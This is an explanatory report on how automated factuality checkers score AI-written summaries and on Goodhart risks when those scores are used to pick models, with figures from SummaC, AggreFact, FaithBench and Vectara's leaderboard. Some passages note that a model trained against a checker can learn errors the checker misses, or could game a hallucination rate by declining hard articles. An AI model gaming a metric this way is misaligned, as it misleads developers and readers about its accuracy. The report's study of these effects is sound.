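# Goodhart risks in using automated factuality metrics to select summarisation models

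## How are factuality scores computed and used to choose a summarisation model?

Automatic summarisation produces a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now do much of this work. Their summaries read well, but some contain statements that the source document does not support, such as a wrong date or a remark attributed to the wrong person. A factuality metric, or *checker*, is a program that tries to catch these errors. It takes a source document and a summary and returns a *score*, usually between 0 and 1, for how well the source supports the summary. A model's score is the average over all of its summaries.

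Developers use scores to choose between *candidates*, which may be different models or different versions and settings of one model. They run the checker over each candidate's summaries and release the candidate with the highest score. This works to the extent that that candidate also writes the most accurate summaries.

Goodhart's law states that a measure becomes a poorer guide to its target once people use it to guide their decisions. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. When schools judge teachers by exam results, for example, the results go up, partly because pupils learn more and partly because lessons turn into exam practice. In summarisation, the measure is the factuality score and the target is the *true faithfulness rate*, the share of a model's summaries in which careful human readers would find no unsupported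 statement. The *Goodhart effect* is the weakening of the link between the two once somebody selects or trains for a high score. This can happen without anyone cheating and without the true rate falling. The true rate may even rise, but by less than the score suggests.

### What makes a summary faithful

A summary is *faithful* (many papers say factually consistent) when its source supports every statement in it. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, put this in terms of *entailment*, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. On their definition a consistent summary contains only statements that the source entails. Take an invented news item:

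> Harwick town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane swimming pool for repairs. The work will take six months and cost £400,000. Councillor Dana Orr voted against the closure.

One summary of the report might read: "Harwick council will shut the Mill Lane pool for repairs. The work will take half a year. Councillor Dana Orr opposed the closure." This summary is *abstractive* because it rewords the source, whereas an *extractive* summary would copy the source's wording. It is also faithful, because each sentence follows from the report. If the last sentence were changed to "Councillor Dana Orr supported the closure," the summary would be unfaithful, even though the other two sentences would still be right.

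Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call unsupported content a hallucination and classify it by whether its material comes from the source. Orr's change of sides is an intrinsic hallucination because it misrepresents material from the source. Calling Harwick "a town of 9,000 people" would be an extrinsic hallucination because the source gives no population.

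The population figure might be correct, and researchers disagree about how to treat true additions. Maynez and colleagues would accept them where they improve the summary, but report no consensus in the field. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, count every unsupported addition as an error, true or not, arguing that summarisers at the time were mostly wrong when they added anything. The evidence for that was then strong. When Maynez and colleagues had annotators read single-sentence news summaries, they found hallucinations in more than 70 per cent of them, and over 90 per cent of the extrinsic ones were false. Those summaries came from small, now outdated models. Still, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that people tend to add outside material to give context, while recent LLMs more often make it up.

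Faithfulness is also separate from truth about the world. If the Harwick reporter misheard and the repairs will really cost £600,000, a summary that gives £400,000 is false but still faithful, and correcting the figure would make it unfaithful. Whether a team measures faithfulness or truth can change which writer scores best. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* applied four checkers that look facts up in external sources, and human summaries scored higher than model summaries by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. Earlier work had rated LLM summaries as more consistent. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that checking against the source alone penalises the context that human writers like to add.

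An average score can cause the same confusion. Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by their average on four tests. Only one of these, Grounding, measures support from a given document. The others cover images, facts from memory and facts from web search. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, at 68.8, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 62.1. But on Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0, a gap wider than the margins of error. A team that used the average to choose a faithful summariser would have picked the wrong model.

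A faithful summary can also be useless. For example, "Dana Orr is a councillor" follows from the Harwick report but leaves out the swimming pool. At the other extreme, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) point out in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* that their consistency measure trivially reaches its maximum when the summary is the entire source. Coverage and brevity therefore need their own measures.

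### Entailment checkers and the averaging formula

The oldest family of checkers still in wide use is based on natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model reads two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a summary, the model takes the document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis.

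In an early test, Kryściński and colleagues used a standard NLI model to classify summary sentences that they had labelled by hand as consistent or inconsistent. Its accuracy was about 52 per cent, where guessing gives 50. They built their own checker, FactCC, by training BERT, a small language model, on sentences from news articles that they had altered by rule. They made inconsistent examples by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by inserting a "not", and consistent ones by translating a sentence into another language and back. FactCC reached 74 per cent on the same test.

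Laban and colleagues traced the trouble with ordinary NLI models to length. Those models had learned from pairs of single sentences, and whole documents confused them. In one case from *SummaC*, the model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although the third sentence had no support at all. When the researchers paired each summary sentence with each document sentence, the same model found the error. Their checker therefore fills a grid with the entailment probability of every pair and reduces the grid to one number:

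$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \max_{i}\, E_{ij}$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is the probability that source sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, and $N$ is the number of sentences in the summary. For each summary sentence the formula keeps the strongest support that any single source sentence gives it, and then it averages over the summary. Applied to the unfaithful Harwick summary, with invented probabilities, the grid might look like this:

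| Source sentence | "Council will shut the pool for repairs" | "The work will take half a year" | "Orr supported the closure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council voted to close the pool | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Six months, £400,000 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Orr voted against the closure | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| **Highest value** | **0.95** | **0.90** | **0.20** |

If a summary's three sentences score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the mean is 0.68. A team that accepts any summary above 0.5 would accept this one, even though it contains a false sentence. Applying the same threshold to the minimum score, 0.20, would reject it. The problem is worse in longer summaries. With nine sentences at 0.95 and one at 0.20, the mean is 0.875.

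Laban and colleagues also tried scoring each summary by its lowest sentence score. On their benchmark of six datasets, this gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on consistent and on inconsistent summaries) of 68.8 per cent, against 72.1 for the mean. The mean probably did better because entailment models sometimes give a low probability to an accurate sentence, and under the minimum rule one such error gives the whole summary a low score. But the mean is lenient towards a summary with a single false sentence. A second version of the checker replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the full distribution of probabilities for each summary sentence. It reached 74.4 per cent, and it also averages over sentences.

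Both the checker and the formula are in current use. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) scores summaries of Indian court judgments with SummaC, counts how many names in the summary also occur in the judgment, and adds an evaluation by a law expert. *Faithful by Design* (2026) uses mean entailment as its main automated measure for clinical-trial summaries from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the correlation with human faithfulness ratings was a modest 0.30.

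### Checkers that ask and answer questions

A second family of metrics is based on the idea that a question should get the same answer from a summary as from its source. Wang and colleagues built the best-known early version, QAGS. It picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers. A question-writing model then generates questions to fit those answers, and QAGS keeps the 20 most probable. A question-answering model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the word overlap between the two answers, averaged over the questions.

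In one example, a rugby report says Joel Moon scored his first try of the season, but the summary credits Kevin Sinfield. The answer to "Who scored their first try of the season?" is therefore "Kevin Sinfield" in the summary and "Joel Moon" in the source, an overlap of zero. A second question has no answer in the source, which also counts as zero, and the answer to a third is "six matches" in both texts. The average score for the three questions would be about 0.33. A developer can see from the answers where the summary went wrong, which is not always possible with an entailment score alone. But the final score is again an average, so a false statement that affects one question in twenty lowers it only slightly.

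In *QuestEval*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) added questions written from the source and tested whether the summary could answer them, giving more weight to those that a trained model rates as important. Questions from the summary measure how much of the summary the source supports (precision), while questions from the source measure how much of the important content the summary covers (recall). The QuestEval score is the harmonic mean of the two. This is awkward for choosing a model, because a candidate can raise its score by covering more of the document without making fewer errors. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *QAFactEval*, arguing that questions from the source may confound consistency with relevance.

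Fabbri and colleagues generated questions only from the summary and tested each component of the pipeline. They found that the choice of question-writing model and the handling of unanswerable questions mattered most. They also compared the entailment and question methods on a toy example. The source reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary says the Knicks beat the Bucks. The entailment method gives the summary a best support score of 0.08. The question method uses the question of whom the Knicks beat and scores the overlap between the source's answer, "the Rockets", and "the Bucks" at 0.20. Both scores are low, as they should be. On harder cases the two methods make partly different mistakes, and a checker that combined them did better than either.

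Question-based checkers are slow and have been partly replaced by the types below, but they still appear in recent work. *QFS-Composer* (2026), which presents a summarisation system for languages with few digital resources, describes QAGS and QuestEval as evaluation frameworks.

### Trained scorers and claim-by-claim checking

FactCC was an early model trained specifically to output a consistency score. Later models differ mainly in their training data, and they are not clearly distinct from entailment-based metrics.

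AlignScore was trained jointly on seven language tasks, including entailment, paraphrase, question answering and fact verification. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it handles long texts by splitting the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or pieces of words), comparing every summary sentence with every chunk, and averaging the highest score for each sentence. This is the SummaC formula with larger source chunks.

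*MiniCheck* (2024) addressed earlier checkers' difficulty with statements whose support is spread over several sentences. To create training examples, GPT-3.5 splits a claim into separate facts, and GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all the pairs. A new version of the document leaves out one sentence, which usually removes the support for that fact, and GPT-4 checks that it has. The training data therefore pairs the same claim with a document that supports it and a nearly identical one that does not fully support it. Training on about 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset brought a 770-million-parameter model close to GPT-4's accuracy as a checker.

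Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) is the trained scorer with the most visible role in choosing models. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes its output as a probability from 0 (hallucinated) to 1 (consistent), with a recommended cut-off of 0.5. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), most of them Vectara staff, report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that HHEM had more than 3.5 million downloads by 2025. Vectara keeps most details of HHEM's training confidential.

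Any of these checkers can check a summary claim by claim instead of sentence by sentence. A single sentence often makes several claims. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a summary sentence in which some airlines say that they can control neither the weather nor labour problems, and experts disagree. The sentence contains four facts, two about what the airlines argue and two about what the experts dispute. In the source, the expert agrees that airlines cannot control the weather and disagrees only about labour, so one of the four facts is false even though the sentence looks broadly right.

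The rule for recombining the claims and the cost of splitting the text both matter for selection. *MiniCheck* tested a strict rule, under which a sentence passes only if every fact in it passes. The checker FActScore instead reports the fraction of facts that pass, which brings back the leniency of averaging. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, splitting into facts left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged, at 75.6 per cent against 75.3, but doubled the cost. The approach is still popular. All four checkers in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact) break the text into claims, though there they compare the claims with external sources and so measure truth about the world.

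### LLM judges

An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose LLM used as a checker without special training. The developer pastes the source and the summary into a prompt and asks for a verdict. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies how far such verdicts shift when the prompt is reworded, includes typical instructions for rating factual consistency from 1 to 5. In one version, a 5 means that all facts align with the source, a 4 allows "minor inaccuracies", and a 1 means that the summary is highly inconsistent and contains hallucinations. Another version defines the same grades by how many statements the source entails. A scale like this tolerates the occasional false statement, as the averaging formula does, because a summary with one small error can still score 4 out of 5.

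Google's Grounding test uses a panel of LLM judges. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the first version, in which three LLMs from different companies (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged each answer in two phases. They first decided whether the answer was eligible, meaning that it dealt with the user's request, and then whether the document supported it. The eligibility phase prevents the easiest way of getting a good score, which is to give an answer that says too little to contain errors. Cheng and colleagues report that the second version has much better judge models.

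Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge prompts an LLM to judge a new summary using examples, which are other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the hallucinations. This works only for articles with such human annotations, so it suits a fixed set of test documents better than a live product.

### Why developers use checkers at all

People could read the summaries instead, and researchers treat careful human judgement as the standard that checkers are meant to match. The main obstacle is cost. Wang and colleagues paid crowd workers one dollar per summary and had three workers judge each one. At that rate, judging one candidate's summaries of the 7,700 articles in Vectara's current test would cost about 23,000 dollars, and Vectara's articles, at up to 32,000 tokens, are far longer than the news stories those workers read. Five candidates would cost five times as much,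 and the next revision of the prompt would mean paying for new judgements.

Paid annotators do not always produce good labels either. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowdsourcing labels for FactCC, but labelled the test sentences themselves because the workers disagreed too often. They cite earlier work that needed twelve annotators per example to reach reasonable agreement.

Running about 13,000 checks cost $0.24 in computing time with *MiniCheck* and $107 with GPT-4 as a judge. Speed also varies widely between families of metrics. On one graphics card, Laban and colleagues measured about 435 documents a minute for the basic SummaC checker and about 23 for QuestEval.

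Trained checkers are also repeatable. A scorer with fixed weights gives the same summary the same score each time, so a team can compare this month's candidate with last year's. LLM judges are less repeatable. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, warn that small changes to a prompt can alter the ratings and that companies frequently update the commercial models behind these judges.

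### From scores to a release

Suppose a news publisher wants automatic summaries under its articles. It has five candidates: two LLMs from outside vendors, each with two possible prompts, and one smaller model that its own engineers have trained. A typical release decision then runs as follows.

1. The team sets aside a development set, say 500 articles of the kind the product will handle.
2. Each candidate summarises all 500.
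3. The checker scores every pair of article and summary.
4. The team reduces each candidate's 500 scores to one figure, either the mean or the share of summaries above a threshold such as 0.5.
5. It ranks the candidates by that figure, perhaps after dropping any that fall below a minimum, and releases the winner.

Choosing the winner in this way, without any training on the score, is *selection*. The choice in step 4 between the mean and the share of summaries above a threshold can decide which model wins. Suppose candidate A has a mean of 0.84 with 91 per cent of its summaries above the threshold, and candidate B has a mean of 0.82 with 94 per cent above it. A wins on the mean, but B wins on the threshold. The threshold counts failures, which is closer to what a reader of the summaries cares about. But it treats a summary at 0.51 like one at 0.99, and if each summary's score is itself an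 average, the Harwick summary still passes despite its false third sentence.

Vectara's public leaderboard uses the same procedure on a larger scale. Vectara asks each LLM to summarise the articles using only the information in the passage and in no more than a fifth of its length. HHEM scores the results, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. A model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that count as hallucinated. Because a model could lower this rate by declining difficult articles, Vectara also publishes an answer rate and limits its top-25 chart to models that answered at least 95 per cent of the time. When the company introduced the current test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite led with a rate of 3.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model in general, had a rate of 13.6 per cent and missed the chart. Vectara says the ranking should help developers and companies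 select models. A publisher that used it this way would be relying on HHEM scores even if it never ran HHEM itself.

### Where the score exerts pressure

Engineers have usually done a good deal of selecting by score before the final ranking. Training produces a series of saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and engineers often keep the one that scores best on the development set. They choose prompts the same way. An engineer who rewrites a prompt twenty times and keeps the highest-scoring wording has selected among twenty candidates, even if only one is presented at the release meeting. Decoding settings, which govern how the model picks each next word, add further versions to try. The team in the example believes it compared five candidates, but counting the discarded versions, it may have compared a hundred, all on the same 500 articles.

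Public rankings also put this pressure on developers who have no contact with the team choosing a model. Intel's *Vectara*, a testimonial page written when HHEM had about 120,000 downloads, advertises that Intel's Neural-Chat-7B model had set a new benchmark on the leaderboard. A firm that gains publicity from a score has a motive to optimise its models for it. Vectara keeps its articles private, and Cheng and colleagues hold back some of their prompts to limit overfitting, or tuning to the specific test questions. This secrecy protects the documents but does less to hide the checker's scoring tendencies, which anyone can study by downloading the open version of HHEM.

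Developers also use factuality scores to select individual summaries and training examples. In *reranking*, also called best-of-n, the system writes several summaries of one document and shows the user the one that the checker scores highest. This selection happens for every document after release, and Ito and colleagues note that it requires fast checkers because a user is waiting. Developers also use checkers to remove low-scoring examples from the data used to train the next model.

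The most direct use is *training against the checker*. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a summary, the checker scores it, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Alternatively, the checker marks the better of two summaries, and the model learns from these preferences. The practice predates chatbots. Laban and colleagues list earlier systems that took their reward from question answering, from entailment, or, for radiology reports, from a comparison of extracted facts. Ito and colleagues describe rewards of this general type as common across text generation. Unlike selection, which only chooses among existing candidates, training can lead a model to write summaries that no candidate would have produced, including ones with errors the checker misses. If a team uses the same checker for the reward, the choice of checkpoint and the final ranking, an error it fails to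 detect will pass all three stages.

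## How well do the scores rank competing models?

A team that releases its highest-scoring candidate relies on the checker to tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones and to rank the models correctly by average score. The release decision depends on the ranking, but most published figures describe how well checkers judge single summaries. A checker can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

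### Single summaries and whole models

*Summary-level accuracy* is the rate at which a checker's verdicts on individual summaries agree with those of human readers. A plain percentage can mislead because most summaries are faithful. If 95 in 100 are, a program that passes everything is right 95 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore prefer balanced accuracy, the measure used in the SummaC tests. *HalluGuard* (2025), a paper presenting a small checker model, writes it as

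$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

The score is the average of the share of faithful summaries that the checker passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it catches. A checker that passes everything therefore scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

*System-level correlation* compares whole models, which this literature calls systems. Researchers average the checker's scores for each model, average the human judgements for each model, and measure how well the two lists agree. A common measure is Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of models, subtracts the number of pairs that the checker puts in the wrong order from the number it puts in the right order, and divides by the total (ties need a small correction). A perfect ranking gives 1, a random one about 0 and a reversed one −1. Take four invented models:

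| Model | True faithfulness rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 0.88 |
| B | 94% | 0.90 |
| C | 90% | 0.85 |
| D | 80% | 0.76 |

The checker ranks five of the six pairs of models correctly, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The pair it gets wrong is A and B, so the team releases B, which writes 50% more unfaithful summaries than A. If the checker had swapped C and D instead, tau would still be 0.67, but the team would have released A, the best model.

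A metric can agree well with people on summaries of the same article and still rank the summarisers poorly. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, collected human judgements of 25 summarisers and compared them with eight automatic metrics. MoverScore's correlation with the human judgements was 0.74 across extractive summaries of the same article, but 0.05 across the averages of the 11 extractive summarisers. Those summarisers probably differed a good deal on any one article but had similar averages, which left little difference for the metric to detect.

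### How often checkers are right about a summary

The answer has long depended on who wrote the summaries. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, pooled nine sets of human-labelled news summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact and sorted them by the age of the summariser. The oldest group came before the Transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. The newest consisted of BART, PEGASUS and T5, which are themselves now outdated. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, balanced accuracy in per cent was as follows:

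| Checker | Oldest summarisers | Early Transformers | BART, PEGASUS, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, basic version | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 |
| SummaC with trained layer | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 |

Across all the checkers tested, the drop from the oldest group to the newest was about 10 points. QAFactEval was the best of these four on the oldest summaries and the worst on the newest. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to newer summarisers making subtler mistakes than old ones, which made obvious errors such as repeating themselves. On XSum, a set of one-sentence BBC news summaries, the pattern was mixed, and QAFactEval did better on the newest group than on the oldest.

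The human labels have errors too. While removing duplicates, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that two datasets had labelled differently, and they resolved the disagreements themselves.

The current standard test is LLM-AggreFact, which came out with the MiniCheck checker in 2024. Its test split holds 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, and each claim has a source text and a human label. Only four of the datasets consist entirely of summaries. The rest include answers to questions, statements from Wikipedia and other material, so the headline average partly reflects performance on tasks other than summarisation.

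That average has risen slowly. *HalluGuard* gives 77.6 per cent for Qwen3-32B, an open general-purpose LLM, in October 2025. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list the public leaderboard as it stood on 15 November 2026, when the best average was 79.5. Their own product, GauntletScore, which combines the verdicts of three models, also reaches 79.5. On the four summarisation sets the three compare like this:

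| Checker | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | TofuEval, media dialogues | TofuEval, meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| nimble-v4-max (leaderboard's best average) | 67.6 | 78.6 | 73.3 | 82.4 |
| GauntletScore | 76.5 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 80.4 |

The CNN/Daily Mail column is the closest to a publisher's release decision, because the checker judges a whole summary of several sentences, while the other sets mostly test one sentence at a time. Two of the three checkers also get their lowest scores in this column. The six systems with the highest overall averages score only 63.9 to 67.8 on it.

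Balanced accuracy does not show how unevenly a checker's errors are split between faithful and unfaithful summaries. One of GauntletScore's components, a commercial checker that Hobbs and Hinson call Reader A, passed 97.4 per cent of the faithful CNN/Daily Mail summaries but caught only 21 of the 57 unfaithful ones (36.8 per cent). GauntletScore caught 33. Reading the summary one sentence at a time helped in about half of the cases that GauntletScore got right and Reader A got wrong. With only 57 unfaithful summaries, the margin of error is wide (69.8 to 83.0 for GauntletScore's balanced accuracy), and Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the product. They had less reason to inflate Reader A's figures, but those figures come from a single prompt that another user might improve on.

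*FaithBench* (2024) is a harder test. Ten LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each summarised its 75 articles. Human annotators marked unsupported content as unwanted, benign (missing from the article but true) or questionable. About a fifth of the 750 summaries were classed as benign or questionable. Automated checkers were right only about 50 per cent of the time.

That figure needs some discounting. The articles came from Vectara's first leaderboard, and the researchers picked the ones on which several checkers, including HHEM, disagreed most. A checker will naturally look worse on cases it found difficult. When Tamber and colleagues left out the grey cases, the open version of HHEM had a balanced accuracy of 52.6 per cent on whole summaries and 66.7 per cent when it checked claim by claim. The best ordinary LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 68.8 per cent.

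Tamber and colleagues also ran the checkers on less selective data. HHEM's balanced accuracy was 76.6 per cent on summaries by BART, PEGASUS and T5, but 64.4 per cent on summaries by early LLMs such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, even though its training data included material from the second collection. The accuracy of GPT-4o as a judge rose from 80.4 to 85.1 per cent with one of the prompts. Newer summaries are therefore not harder for every checker, and a team cannot assume that a checker's accuracy on one generation of models holds for the next.

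Checkers with similar accuracy also flag different summaries. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) examined five checkers on LLM-AggreFact, which they divided into 14 datasets. The two best, GPT-4-turbo and a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model, had average balanced accuracies of 76.2 and 77.4 per cent. Yet on five of the datasets, the two agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. A team that swapped one for the other might therefore get a different ranking of its candidate models, even though the checkers' published accuracies are almost the same.

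### Why a weak checker can still rank models correctly

A checker that misses most unfaithful summaries may nevertheless put models in the right order. Let $h$ be the share of a model's summaries that are unfaithful, $c$ the share of those that the checker catches, and $f$ the share of faithful summaries that it flags by mistake. The checker then flags this share of the model's summaries:

$$\text{flagged} = c\,h + f\,(1-h) = f + (c-f)\,h$$

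If $c$ and $f$ are the same for every model and $c$ is larger than $f$, a model with more unfaithful summaries always has a higher flagged share. Any checker that is better than guessing will then rank the models correctly, given enough documents.

Reader A's results on CNN/Daily Mail give $c$ = 0.368 and $f$ = 0.026. A model with 5 per cent unfaithful summaries would have 4.3 per cent flagged, and a model with 10 per cent would have 6.0 per cent. Both figures are below the true rates, and the gap shrinks from 5 points to 1.7, but the better model still ranks higher.

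Now suppose that the better model paraphrases more freely and the checker wrongly flags 4.5 per cent of its faithful summaries instead of 2.6. Its flagged share rises to 6.1 per cent, and it ranks below a model with twice as many unfaithful summaries. A difference of that size in $f$ is plausible. On XSum, where summaries paraphrase heavily, Reader A wrongly flagged 23.5 per cent of the faithful ones. Scoring more documents would not correct the ranking, because the error is *checker bias*, the part of a model's score error that remains however many documents the team scores.

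Random error shrinks as more articles are scored. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) compared scores from about 100 articles with scores from the full CNN/Daily Mail test set of 11,490. The variance of the models' average scores fell by about 99 per cent, as statistical theory predicts for 115 times as many articles. Rankings from two random samples of 100 articles typically agreed with a tau of 0.6 to 0.8, whereas rankings from samples the size of the full set were almost identical.

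For the publisher with 500 development articles, a flagged share of 10 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. With 7,700 articles, it would be about 0.3 points. Scoring more articles makes the checker's ranking more stable, which is an advantage over human reading, but the ranking can still be wrong.

### Large gaps and small gaps

Deutsch and colleagues also asked how large the gap between two models' scores must be before a metric ranks them reliably. They studied ROUGE, for two decades the standard measure in summarisation research, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. Over all pairs of models, ROUGE's tau with human judgement was 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on another. For pairs whose scores differed by less than half a ROUGE point, it fell to 0.08 and 0.0.

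The average improvement that recent papers had reported over earlier models was also half a point, so ROUGE was close to useless for the comparisons that researchers most often made with it. Its good reputation came mostly from pairs of models with gaps of 5 to 10 points, which it tended to order correctly. BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, did better than ROUGE on close pairs but was also less reliable on them than on pairs overall. On one dataset, its tau was 0.77 over all pairs and 0.42 over the closest fifth.

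Some of that decline comes from noise in the human judgements, which cannot reliably rank two nearly equal models from 100 summaries each. The closest fifth of pairs in the smaller dataset also contained only about 24 pairs. Deutsch and colleagues call their figures the best available estimates and ask for more human judgements.

Bhandari and colleagues had approached the same problem by keeping only the models people rated highest, and their results vary more. When extractive and abstractive models were pooled, every metric's correlation with human judgement fell as the group shrank, sometimes below zero. Among the abstractive models alone, ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, stayed highly correlated however small the group. A metric can therefore work among strong models of one kind and fail when the field is mixed, as it usually is when a team compares vendors. The study had too few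 models for significance tests.

These two studies apply to factuality checkers only as a warning, because ROUGE does not look at the source and the human judgements measured whether a summary covered the important content, not whether it was faithful. The statistical problem should still apply, since any measure with errors will rank models that differ widely in quality more reliably than models that are similar, and the final candidates for a release are usually similar.

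### Copying and the ranking of good abstractive models

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, ran the corresponding test on two trained factuality checkers, FactCC and DAE, using human faithfulness ratings for 16 summarisers. DAE checks whether the source entails the grammatical relations between a summary's words. For comparison, they used density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its source. Density does not take meaning into account, so it gives the same score to faithful and unfaithful summaries that copy equally.

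They then counted how often each measure put a pair of summarisers in the same order as people did. The last column covers only summarisers that people rated above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness and that copied relatively little:

| Measure | All pairs | Faithful, abstractive summarisers only |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |

Over all pairs, density, a measure of copied text, ranks summarisers just as well as either checker. Summarisers that copy long passages make few mistakes, so any metric that rewards copying will rank a mixed field quite well. Good abstractive summarisers all copy little, so density can't help to rank them, and the two checkers ranked pairs of them wrongly more than half the time. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from a subset of 16 summarisers. But the checkers' scores also correlated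 much more strongly with density (0.59 for FactCC and 0.76 for DAE) than with human ratings (0.36 and 0.38).

Durmus and colleagues showed that training can reduce this dependence. They trained a checker with a penalty for encoding information about density. It ordered 85.3 per cent of all pairs correctly and 59.2 per cent of the pairs in the difficult group. That is a clear improvement, though 59.2 per cent is not far above chance.

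The newer checkers in Godbole and Jia's study still rely on shared wording. In the summarisation datasets, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the source's phrasing. They also rejected supported claims more often when the summariser had used its own wording. When Godbole and Jia made the 7-billion-parameter checker read documents in 500-token chunks, it rejected more of the claims that combine distant parts of a text. A checker that splits long sources may therefore give a lower score to a summariser that combines information from across a long report than to one that copies a sentence from each section.

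### Tests on newer checkers

Godbole and Jia also compared rankings directly, using eight of their datasets that each contained texts written by at least six models. For each pair of models, they tested whether the human labels showed a statistically significant difference in error rate, and whether the checker's verdicts showed the same. The checker was wrong if it found a difference where people found none, or missed one that people found. GPT-4-turbo was wrong on 26 per cent of pairs and the MiniCheck model on 20 per cent.

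Where people significantly preferred one model, none of the five checkers significantly preferred the other. This is the best recent evidence in favour of ranking models by checker, but the test gave reversals little chance to appear because most pairs were too close for the human labels to separate. Some of the datasets also contain answers to questions instead of summaries.

The checkers were much worse at estimating how many errors a model makes. On summaries of media dialogues, GPT-4-turbo underestimated one model's share of unfaithful summaries by nearly 30 percentage points. All five checkers had balanced accuracies between 68 and 72 per cent on this data, yet a smaller MiniCheck model overestimated error rates. A team with a rule such as "release nothing with more than 5 per cent unfaithful summaries" could pass or fail the same model depending on which checker it used.

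A scoring error can change the ranking only if it differs between models, as these errors sometimes did. On recent news articles, GPT-4-turbo overstated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for models of about 7 billion parameters and by 0.8 points for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A publisher comparing its own small model with a vendor's large one could therefore be putting the small model at a disadvantage of 6 or 7 points that is unrelated to its accuracy.

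### Vectara's leaderboard

The best-known public ranking based on an automated checker is Vectara's hallucination leaderboard. Its first version used about 1,000 mostly short articles, and the top models eventually scored too similarly for it to distinguish them well. In late 2025, Vectara replaced that set with more than 7,700 articles, about half of them technically complex, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* page lists the current checker as HHEM-2.3, a commercial model that may behave differently from the open HHEM-2.1.

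In the table of 22 October 2026, the newest models unexpectedly did worse than some older ones. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 per cent. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table covers too many articles for chance to explain gaps of 5 points. Either the newer models add more unsupported material to their summaries, or HHEM wrongly flags more of their faithful summaries.

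Human labels exist only for the earlier board. *FaithBench* describes its ranking of ten LLMs as largely in line with a popular hallucination leaderboard, but Tamber and colleagues found that Vectara's board and the human labels put 16 of the 45 pairs among the ten models in opposite order. That is more than a third of the pairs and, assuming no ties, gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.29.

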